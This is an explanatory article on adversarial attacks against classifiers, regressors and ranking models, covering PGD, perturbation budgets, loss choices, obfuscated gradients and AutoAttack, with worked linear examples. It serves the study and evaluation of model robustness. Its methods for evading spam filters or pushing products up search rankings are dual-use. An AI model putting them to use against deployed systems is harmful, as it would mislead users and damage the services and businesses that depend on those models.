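# Adversarial attacks on classification, regression and ranking models

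## Background: models, outputs and attackers

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input or training data that pushes the output in a direction the attacker wants. Most research on such attacks concerns models that assign inputs to classes. Other models return a number or an ordered list, and their attackers have different goals, such as inflating a valuation or moving a product from the fifth page of search results to the first.

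A spam filter is a classifier, which labels each email as spam or legitimate. A program that estimates house prices is a regression model, which takes inputs such as floor area, building age and postcode and returns a price. The product search on a shop's website is a ranking model, which takes a query and returns the shop's products in order, best match first. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), separates classification from regression by the values the model predicts, which are discrete for classification and continuous for regression. A ranked list is also discrete, but it covers many items at once, so the position of one product depends on all the others.

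### Scores and output rules

Classification, regression and ranking models all first compute one or more real numbers, called scores, and then apply an output rule that turns the scores into what the user receives.

A two-class filter needs only one score. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, write it as g(x), where x is the list of numbers that describes the email or file. The label is "legitimate" if g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise. A model with more classes computes a score for each and outputs the class with the highest score. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, write this label as k(x) = argmax f_l(x), where f_l(x) is the score for class l.

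The house-price model also has one score, and its output rule returns that score unchanged. In text search, as *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a search engine computes a relevance score f(q, d) for each query q and document d, then sorts the documents by score. Image search often uses distances instead. A neural network maps the query picture and each product picture to points in a common space, and the products nearest to the query come first.

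The output rule determines how a small change in a score affects the output. If the score for a house rises slightly, so does the predicted price. An email's label or the order of a list normally stays the same until the margin closes. The margin is the gap in score between the top class and the runner-up, or between two items in the list. A regression model has no such gap, so nearly every perturbation changes the prediction a little, and someone has to choose a tolerance, t, above which the error counts as a successful attack. For a house price, t might be £20,000.

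### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within a stated limit, to change the model's output in the way the attacker wants. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, in which an image classifier labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different label to a second picture that people can't tell apart from the first.

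The attacker may change the original input x by any δ whose size, ‖δ‖, is at most the perturbation budget, ε. Size is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. For example, in a picture of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8, while changing one pixel by 0.9 has a size of 0.9 in both norms. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows the change to every pixel but not the change to one pixel, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the change to one pixel.

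The altered input must also remain a possible input. For images, this means keeping every pixel between a lower and an upper bound, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls a box constraint. To leave the background of a photograph unchanged, an attacker can set both bounds for each background pixel to its original value.

Norms suit images because a small change in brightness rarely alters what the image shows, but they suit other data less well. For spam, a limit on the number of words changed is more natural, since too many substitutions would ruin the message. In tabular data, even a small change can alter the correct answer. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) illustrates this with a loan application. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one entry, but it makes the applicant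 a worse risk, so a model that then rejects the application has made no mistake. The attacker also cannot change some entries, such as a date of birth, and must keep others consistent, so that a total debt still equals the sum of the individual debts. House-price models take tabular data too, so ε alone gives little indication of whether an attack on one is realistic.

### Knowledge, timing and goals

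A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which give the slope of a score with respect to each number in the input. This is a generous assumption, and NIST says its main purpose is to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Many grey-box cases fall between the two, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters.

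Black-box attackers often train a surrogate model, which stands in for the target and lets them compute gradients. In the method Biggio and colleagues described, attackers collect data similar to the target's training data, have the target label it, and train the surrogate on those labels. They then attack the surrogate, hoping that the resulting inputs also fool the target. Biggio and Roli add that every black-box attacker knows something about the target. For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals.

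Attacks fall into two families, depending on when they occur. An evasion attack alters a trained model's inputs at prediction time, leaving the model itself unchanged. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, so that training produces a faulty model.

The attacker's goal is any wrong output in an untargeted attack and a particular wrong output in a targeted one. This is the more common usage, shared by NIST and Dyrmishi and colleagues. Biggio and Roli instead use "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs or users, and call an attack "error-specific" if it seeks a particular wrong output and "error-generic" if any will do. For a spam filter, the two goals are the same because each email has only one wrong label. For a price estimate, an untargeted attack pushes the figure as far off as possible, while a targeted attack moves it to a chosen value.

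Attacks on ranking models also differ in which of two inputs they alter. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) separates the candidate attack, which alters an item in the list, from the query attack, which alters the query. In the paper's examples, a dishonest seller carries out a candidate attack by retouching a product photo so that it rises in the results, and an advertising company between the shopper and the search engine carries out a query attack by perturbing the shopper's query picture to promote or demote particular goods.

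### The attack as an optimisation problem

Nearly all of these attacks fit one template:

maximise J(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ a valid input.

J is the attacker's objective, a real number that grows as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, instead fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest δ that produces it. With a fixed budget, the attack may fail to change the output, and with a fixed goal, the change to the input may be large enough to notice. The fixed budget seems better for judging security. As Biggio and colleagues point out, a defender can easily defeat an input that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to get as far past the boundary as possible.

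The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the ℓ∞ version one round of it reads

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇J(x_now)) ),

where ∇J is the gradient of the objective, α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the permitted region. (The name says "descent" because climbing J is the same as descending −J.)

Suppose the input is a picture, ε is 0.03, α is 0.01, and one pixel has an original brightness of 0.50. The attacker computes the gradient, finds that J rises as this pixel gets brighter, and raises it to 0.51. Every other pixel also changes by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its own slope. The slopes are different at the new picture, so the attacker computes the gradient again before the next step. After three steps in the same direction, the pixel is at 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, which is outside the budget, so the projection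 returns it to 0.53. The loop runs for a fixed number of rounds or until J stops growing. With an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation δ to length ε whenever it is longer than that. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε.

This is not guaranteed to find the worst input, because the objective for a neural network has many separate peaks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested how much that matters for image classifiers by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs found many distinct peaks of almost equal height, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues therefore conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better on the networks and budgets they tried, though they allowed that isolated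 higher peaks might exist. Biggio and colleagues had earlier found that the search could stall in a flat region far from any real data. They added a term to J that draws the attack towards known legitimate samples, but this requires more changes to the input.

The type of output affects the attack through J. A label does not work as an objective because it stays constant over whole regions and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker instead uses the scores and maximises the best wrong score minus the right one, max f_l(x + δ) − f_k(x + δ), where k is the correct class and l runs over the others. The label flips when this difference turns positive. The defender's corresponding measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker alters every input within the budget. Clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered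 inputs.

When a model's output is numerical, an attacker can directly optimise the change in that output. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) maximises the distance between the old output and the new one, ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖. If the output is a single number, such as a price, the attacker can choose a direction and push f(x + δ) up or down. Maximising the distance would work poorly against a classifier, because a large change in the scores may move the input further from the decision boundary and leave the label unchanged.

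A rank is a whole number, so, like a class label, it has no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues therefore express the goal of ranking item c ahead of item x as an inequality between distances to the query, d(q, c) < d(q, x). They sum the amounts by which c violates these inequalities, Σ max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x)), over all rival items and all the queries of interest, and use PGD to reduce the sum. Swapping the two distances gives the attack that moves an item down the ranking. The gradient, step and projection work as they do against a classifier.

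Defenders also use the loop in adversarial training, which runs it while the model is learning and trains the model on the results. NIST counts this among the most promising defences, along with randomized smoothing, which takes a vote or an average of the model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input.

### Where the subject came from

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen words could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. NIST traces the field back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. Many papers instead date the field to 2013 and 2014, when researchers discovered that image classifiers are easy to fool. Biggio and Roli call this later date a misconception.

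Later attacks followed the pattern of two papers from 2013. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for something they found while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of pictures "ostrich" by changing them in ways that are hard to see. Their examples also fooled other networks, to varying degrees. Among their classifiers of handwritten digits, the error rate on examples made for a different network ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files as well as a digit classifier. Their algorithm already used the gradient, the step and the projection that deep learning researchers later rediscovered.

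Those networks are long obsolete. Results on any model from before 2025 can show how and why an attack works, but they are not estimates of how a current system would fare.

Regression attracted some early work, including a 2013 game-theoretic treatment by Großhans and colleagues, cited in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025), but the topic stayed small. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) describes it as "critical yet understudied". An astronomer's blog post, *What's an adversarial attack against a regression?* (2019), complained that nobody had a clear definition of success. According to *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), part of the explanation is that regression has no margin, so it is unclear what an attack should aim at or what counts as success.

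Research on attacks still focuses mostly on classifiers. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 61 attacks designed for tabular data, where numerical prediction is common, and found that 58 targeted classifiers. They suggest that this is because regression datasets are scarcer, threats to regression models arise less often, and classification is easier to study. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) still finds little work on how well regression models withstand poisoning of their training data.

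Attacks on ranking have the longest practical history of the three, though academic study of them is recent. Website owners have stuffed pages with keywords to climb the search results since the early days of the web, and search engines became fairly good at catching them. Neural ranking models brought the problem back, because they inherit the weaknesses of neural networks, and the changes that exploit those weaknesses are much harder to spot than repeated keywords. Zhou and colleagues described their 2020 paper as the first thorough study of adversarial attacks on ranking. The first workshop on robust information retrieval, *Robust-IR @ SIGIR 2025* (2025), followed five years later.

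## One linear model read as a classifier, a regressor and a ranker

A linear model can act as a classifier, a regressor or a ranker, with only the output rule changing, and it is simple enough that we can work out the best attack on it by hand. For example, a model with two features and weights w = (3, 4) gives an input x the score w·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, so x = (1, 0.5) scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5.

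### How far an attacker can move the score

An attacker who adds δ to the input changes the score from w·x to w·x + w·δ. The change, w·δ, does not depend on x, so the best perturbation is the same for every input.

To raise the score within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker changes each input by the full ε, raising it if its weight is positive and lowering it if its weight is negative. This adds 3ε + 4ε = 7ε to the score. At ε = 0.1, the input becomes (1.1, 0.6) and the score rises by 0.7 to 5.7.

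An ℓ2 budget limits the length of δ to ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most the length of w times the length of δ, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w. Since w = (3, 4) has length 5, the largest change is 5ε. At ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), which raises the score by 0.5. The ℓ∞ attacker can raise the score more because it can use (0.1, 0.1), whose ℓ2 length of 0.141 exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

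Both results are cases of one formula:

largest change in score = ε · ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the maximum of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The quantity ‖w‖\* is called the dual norm of the weights, and *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) uses this definition to study attacks on linear regressors under any norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In general, the dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and Balda and colleagues derive the perturbation that reaches the maximum:

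δ_i = ε · sign(w_i) · |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1).

Setting q = 1 gives the sign attack and q = 2 gives the step along w. Under an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, for a gain of 0.4 here. If several weights tie for largest, any split of the budget between their features gives the same gain, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

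The formula also works backwards. To move the score by an amount m, the attacker needs a budget of m / ‖w‖\*.

These changes are modest with two inputs but add up over many. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the ℓ∞ result as εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is now the average size of a weight. Here that is 0.1 × 3.5 × 2 = 0.7. With the same average weight and 784 inputs, one per pixel of a small image, the score would shift by 274, even though no pixel changed by more than 0.1. Random noise is far weaker because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight were 3.5 and each pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically change by about 10.

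### The three output rules

Suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and can therefore put the score anywhere between 4.3 and 5.7.

Suppose the model is a spam filter that labels a message as spam if it scores 4 or more. The message scores 5, a margin of 1, and the attacker can lower the score only to 4.3, so the label cannot flip. Flipping it takes a budget just over 1/7, or about 0.143. An attack with a smaller budget does not change the label the user sees.

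A message that scores 4.5 flips at about 0.071, and one that scores 8 flips at 0.571. The filter's robust accuracy depends on how many messages lie close to the threshold, and in high dimensions nearly all of them may be that close. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, on pixels between 0 and 1.

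Suppose the score is a house price in units of £100,000. The attacker can move the £500,000 estimate by up to £70,000 in either direction, and can reach any figure in between by scaling δ down. For example, half the perturbation, (0.05, 0.05), gives £535,000. With any budget above zero, the attacker can change the estimate, and the maximum shift is the same for every house.

Requiring the predicted price to stay fixed would make no sense. As *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* argues, a regressor has to respond to its inputs, and the only model that never does is a useless constant. With a tolerance of £20,000, the attack succeeds once 7ε exceeds 0.2, which takes a budget of about 0.029. The tolerance plays the same role as the margin does for a label, but it is chosen by the person judging the attack, while the margin comes from the model. *DTP-Attack*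 (2026), which targets models that predict the path of a moving object, counts an attack as successful only when a chosen error measure passes a set threshold. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* takes its threshold from the data instead. Its defence penalises a change in the prediction only if the change is larger than the difference in true value between a training example and its nearest neighbour.

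The size of the error also depends on whether it is measured from the true value or from the model's original estimate. If the house is really worth £520,000, the original estimate of £500,000 is already £20,000 too low. An attacker who pushes the estimate down to £430,000 raises the error to £90,000, of which the attack accounts for £70,000.

Finally, suppose the model ranks products and three rivals score 5.3, 5.6 and 7.0. The product starts in fourth place, and a score of 5.7 moves it to second. Reaching third place requires a budget just over 0.3/7, or 0.043, while second requires just over 0.086 and first just over 0.286. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the score rises only to 5.5 and the product reaches third place.

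The perturbation needed to move up the ranking depends on the rivals' scores as much as on the model. If the second-placed product had scored 5.8 instead of 5.6, the same perturbation would have raised the attacker's product one place instead of two. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), which attacks text search, gives the general condition that an item must outscore the item now ranked k-th to enter the top k results. The attacker doesn't set that threshold, and it can change. If all four sellers make the same perturbation, all four scores rise by 0.7 and the order stays the same.

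*Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) draws the distinction formally. It first defines robustness as the smallest change that raises a document's score. For a linear ranker this is practically zero, because any tiny step in the right direction raises the score. (Rankers and regressors built from decision trees are different, because their scores stay constant over whole regions. The claim that any budget changes the number therefore holds for linear models but not for every regressor.) The paper then defines pairwise robustness as the smallest change that lifts one document above another. For a linear ranker, this is never much more than the distance between the two documents' inputs, because an attacker can always copy the rival's input and add a small step that raises the score. Usually a smaller change is enough. For example,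 if the rival scoring 5.6 has the input (1.2, 0.5), copying it takes a change of ℓ2 length 0.2, while a step along w matches its score at length 0.6/5 = 0.12.

Smaller weights limit how far an attacker can move the score, but whether that helps depends on the output. Halving both weights halves the largest shift in a price, from £70,000 to £35,000, though the prices may then be wrong even without an attack. For a ranker, halving the weights also halves every gap between scores, so the attacker needs the same budget as before. Goren and colleagues nevertheless found that a stronger training penalty on large weights made rankings steadier. Their test documents came from a contest in which 52 students rewrote pages over eight rounds to climb the results for 31 queries. The weight penalty probably helped because the training loss of their linear ranker, RankSVM, also penalises any gap smaller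 than 1 between a more relevant and a less relevant document. This discourages training from shrinking the gaps along with the weights.

### Perturbing the query

A query attack, unlike a candidate attack, moves every score in the list at once.

Let the query be q = (1, 1) and let each candidate's score be its dot product with q. Candidate a = (3, 4) scores 7 and candidate b = (4, 2) scores 6, a gap of 1. When the attacker adds δ to the query, the gap becomes

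(q + δ)·(a − b) = 1 + δ·(a − b), with a − b = (−1, 2).

The difference between the candidates now plays the role of the weights. Its ℓ1 norm is 3, so an ℓ∞ budget of 1/3 is enough to make their scores equal. The best perturbation is (1/3, −1/3), which changes the query to (4/3, 2/3) and gives both candidates a score of 20/3. With any larger budget, an attacker can put b first.

For a given query, the gap between two scores depends only on how the candidates differ. Raising both parts of the query by 1/3 adds 7/3 to a's score and 2 to b's, so the gap widens by 1/3. If b is replaced with (3, 3), which also scores 6, the gap is still 1, but the difference between the candidates becomes (0, 1) and the attacker needs a budget of 1, three times as much as before. Two candidates with similar profiles are hard to swap by changing the query, because almost any change helps or hurts both.

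A third candidate, c = (6, −0.5), shows that the runner-up is not always the easiest rival to promote. It scores 5.5 and starts in last place behind a and the original b. Its gap to a is 1.5, but the difference, (−3, 4.5), has an ℓ1 norm of 7.5, so c draws level with a at a budget of only 0.2. An attacker who uses the perturbation of 1/3 to promote b also raises c to 7.67, well above both a and b. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, describe the same kind of side effect in image search, where a perturbed picture of a lamp may bring up shelves and toasters.

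The same arithmetic applies to a classifier with several classes. Each class's weight vector takes the place of a candidate, and the input takes the place of the query. *DeepFool* (2015) finds the smallest ℓ2 perturbation for a linear classifier by measuring the distance from the input to the boundary between the predicted class and every other class, then choosing the nearest boundary.

Many text search engines also score documents by a dot product. In dense retrieval, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes it, one neural network turns the query into a vector, another does the same for each passage, and the engine returns the passages with the largest dot products. The attacker edits words rather than the vector itself, so each edit passes through a nonlinear network before the linear scoring step.

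### Goals and measures compared

In the table, a and b are two candidates in a query attack, and the conditions hold exactly for linear scores. The label row assumes two classes.

| Output | Possible goals | Condition for success | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | ε‖w‖\* exceeds the margin | Robust accuracy |
| Number | Largest possible error, a push up or down, or a chosen value | ε‖w‖\* exceeds the tolerance t | Increase in error, such as mean squared error |
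| Ranked list | An item moved up or down, or into the top k | Candidate attack: ε‖w‖\* exceeds the gap to the rival. Query attack: ε‖a − b‖\* exceeds the gap | Change in rank |

There are several ways to measure rank change, and they can give different results for the same attack. Zhou and colleagues divide an item's rank by the length of the list, so the product that climbed from fourth of four to second went from 100% to 50%. Goren and colleagues compare whole lists. One of their measures, the Kendall tau distance, is the share of pairs that have swapped order, which is two out of six here. Another records only whether the top result has changed, so it shows no effect here.

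### Where the linear picture fails for deep networks

Near a given input, a deep network's score is roughly a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of w. Balda and colleagues obtain this approximation by replacing each layer with a linear one and multiplying the results together. The perturbation size needed to flip a label is then roughly the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. The gradient differs between inputs, so no single perturbation is best for all of them. For a model with many outputs, such as one that colours a black-and-white photograph, finding the ℓ∞ perturbation that changes the whole output most is NP-hard even after the linear approximation, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

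How good the approximation is depends on the network. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured it on the loss ℓ, the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce. They define γ(ε, x) as the largest difference, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and the value that the gradient predicts. It follows that

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

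γ would be zero if the loss were linear. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, γ was around 0.1 for networks trained against attacks of four or more steps. It was around 10 for networks trained against attacks of one or two steps, so the linear estimate is of little use for them.

In a linear model, tripling the budget triples the change in score. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for which a larger step does less harm. After training against one-step attacks of size 8/255, the network's accuracy fell sharply under a one-step attack of size 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, because the loss rises and falls along the attack direction.

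A linear approximation can also give the wrong attack direction. For a linear score, one-step and many-step attacks point the same way. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared the two directions while a network was training against one-step attacks. Within 100 batches of training data, the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. After the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a weak three-step attack was as high as 86%. An evaluator who relied on the linear approximation, or on an attack that depends on it, would have concluded that this network was robust.

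Curvature can also protect a model. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network can, in principle, stay constant around each training example while giving different examples different outputs, which a linear model cannot do. This suits a classifier, whose output should ideally stay flat around each input and change in between. A price model gains less from this, since a slightly larger house should usually get a slightly higher price.

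## Attacks on class labels

To change a classifier's label, an attacker changes the gaps between the class scores, called logits when the model is a neural network. An attacker who sees only the label needs other methods. Suppose a three-class classifier gives a photograph of a dog the logits 4.0 for dog, 3.2 for wolf and 1.0 for cat. The margin between the top two classes is 0.8.

### Untargeted and targeted objectives

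An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class beats the right one. If y is the correct class and z_i is the logit of class i, the condition is

z_i > z_y for at least one i ≠ y.

Wolf is the closest rival, and it has to gain 0.8 on dog. A targeted attack on class t has to satisfy a whole set of inequalities at once:

z_t > z_i for every i ≠ t.

To get the label "cat", the attacker must make up 3.0 on dog and also 2.2 on wolf.

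The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits. The average ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 1.94 for the easiest wrong digit, 3.47 for a randomly chosen one and 6.03 for the hardest. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original image.

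### Three losses

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the cross-entropy loss, and many attackers simply maximise the same loss. It uses the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). The dog photograph gets probabilities of 0.667, 0.300 and 0.033. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, here 0.405, and its gradient with respect to the picture is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summing over the wrong classes.

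A step along this gradient pushes dog down with weight 0.333, wolf up with weight 0.300 and cat up with weight 0.033.

The Carlini-Wagner loss is the objective from the background section, the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. Here it is 3.2 − 4.0 = −0.8. It always gives the dog logit a weight of −1 and the wolf logit a weight of +1.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR. It divides the same gap by the distance between the highest and third-highest logits:

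DLR = −(z_y − best wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit) = −0.8 / 3.0 = −0.267.

Multiplying all the logits by 10, to 40, 32 and 10, leaves the label of every picture unchanged, so the classifier is neither more nor less secure. But the probability of dog rises to 0.9997, and the weight on dog in the cross-entropy gradient falls from 0.333 to 0.0003. Because each logit is also ten times as steep, the gradient shrinks only about a hundredfold overall. If the factor is 200, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probabilities to exactly 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient is zero. After multiplying by 10, DLR is still −8/30 = −0.267. The Carlini-Wagner loss becomes −8, but its gradient keeps the same direction, though Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle disable this loss too.

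PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so small gradients do not weaken it. It fails when rounding turns the entries into zeros, because the pixels then stop changing. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10 image classification. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. The unmodified network had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. An attack using the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 79.7%, while one using the DLR loss left 41.2%.

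Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation can end up with a larger one than necessary if they use cross-entropy as the loss. Carlini and Wagner minimise ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f is the loss and the constant c sets its weight relative to the size of the perturbation. With cross-entropy, they found that the slope of the loss averaged about one millionth near the original picture and one half near the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the attack should keep the perturbation small. In their comparison of seven losses on the digit classifier, with random targets, cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average perturbation of 4.35, against 3.47 for the margin between logits. The same margin computed on softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time.

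Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, is a real example of multiplied logits. A developer trains one network, divides its logits by a constant to get softer probabilities, and trains a second network to reproduce them. Early tests suggested that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that the second network ended up with very large logits, which stopped existing attacks from working. They changed a standard attack to shrink the logits back down, made two other small changes, and got the label they wanted on 96.4% of digits by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

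DLR divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, because using the second-highest instead would always give a ratio of −1 for a correctly classified picture. It therefore needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four. Its advantage over the Carlini-Wagner loss is small on average. Over 43 networks, Croce and Hein's attack left an average robust accuracy of 48.5% with DLR, 49.5% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 54.0% with cross-entropy. DLR's main benefit is that its failures are smaller. On individual networks, it was never more than 5 percentage points worse than the Carlini-Wagner loss and was up to 21 points better.

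### Hidden gradients and AutoAttack

Large logits are one of several ways a defence can deny an attacker a useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three, and a way around each.

A defence may include a step with no usable gradient. For example, it might round every pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before classification, so that a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations of the attack.

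Other defences transform the input at random, so the gradient is different each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Some defences run a long loop of computation before classifying, which can make the gradient vanish or explode as it passes back through the loop. The attacker avoids this by rewriting the problem in terms of a new variable whose gradient does not pass through the loop.

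Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

The paper also lists five warning signs of hidden gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
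- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The last of the five signs appears in the network from the previous section that withstood a step of 6/255 better than one of 2/255. Researchers then began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this because the signs do not cover every case of hidden gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already warned that the list might be incomplete.

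Croce and Hein responded by running several different attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, has four components with fixed settings, so it needs no tuning for each new defence. The last column of the table shows each component's largest overestimate of a network's robust accuracy, compared with the best of the four.

| Component | How it works | Largest overestimate, in percentage points |
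|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size, untargeted | 89 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | The same search, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes | Under 12 |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary to a target class | 59 |
| Square Attack | Random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients | 70 |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the objective or if the best value has stopped improving. It then restarts from the best point. Targeting nine classes in turn takes more compute than one untargeted run but usually finds more adversarial examples. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted DLR attack and 35.9% under the targeted one.

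Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers. In 48 cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. One network had a robust accuracy of 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the DLR attack. Another had a clean accuracy of 79.3% and a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB failed on every image, but the two versions of APGD reduced the network's accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. The combined attacks reduced it to 18.5%, because APGD succeeded on some images that Square Attack missed.

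AutoAttack became the standard test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to score defences. But it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum requirement. For example, the defence in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) picks the highest-scoring class in the middle of the computation, so a tiny change to the input can abruptly alter everything that follows. Wang expected that alone to make gradient attacks fail, and so added attacks computed on several surrogates, including the network without the new component.

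### Why classifiers have adversarial examples

Earlier explanations of adversarial examples include the linearity described in the previous section and networks' reliance on patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. For each class, they estimate the number of dimensions of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The set for a standard network has about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary along only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every point, so a picture of a dog is almost always close to the set for "cat".

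They support this with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid. The average squared distance from a random picture to the region falls from about 500 when the region has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all of them. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7. The model explains the trend but not why real adversarial perturbations are so small. A comparison of 18 networks of varying robustness provides better evidence, since those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation, however, and training a network against attacks could plausibly change both.

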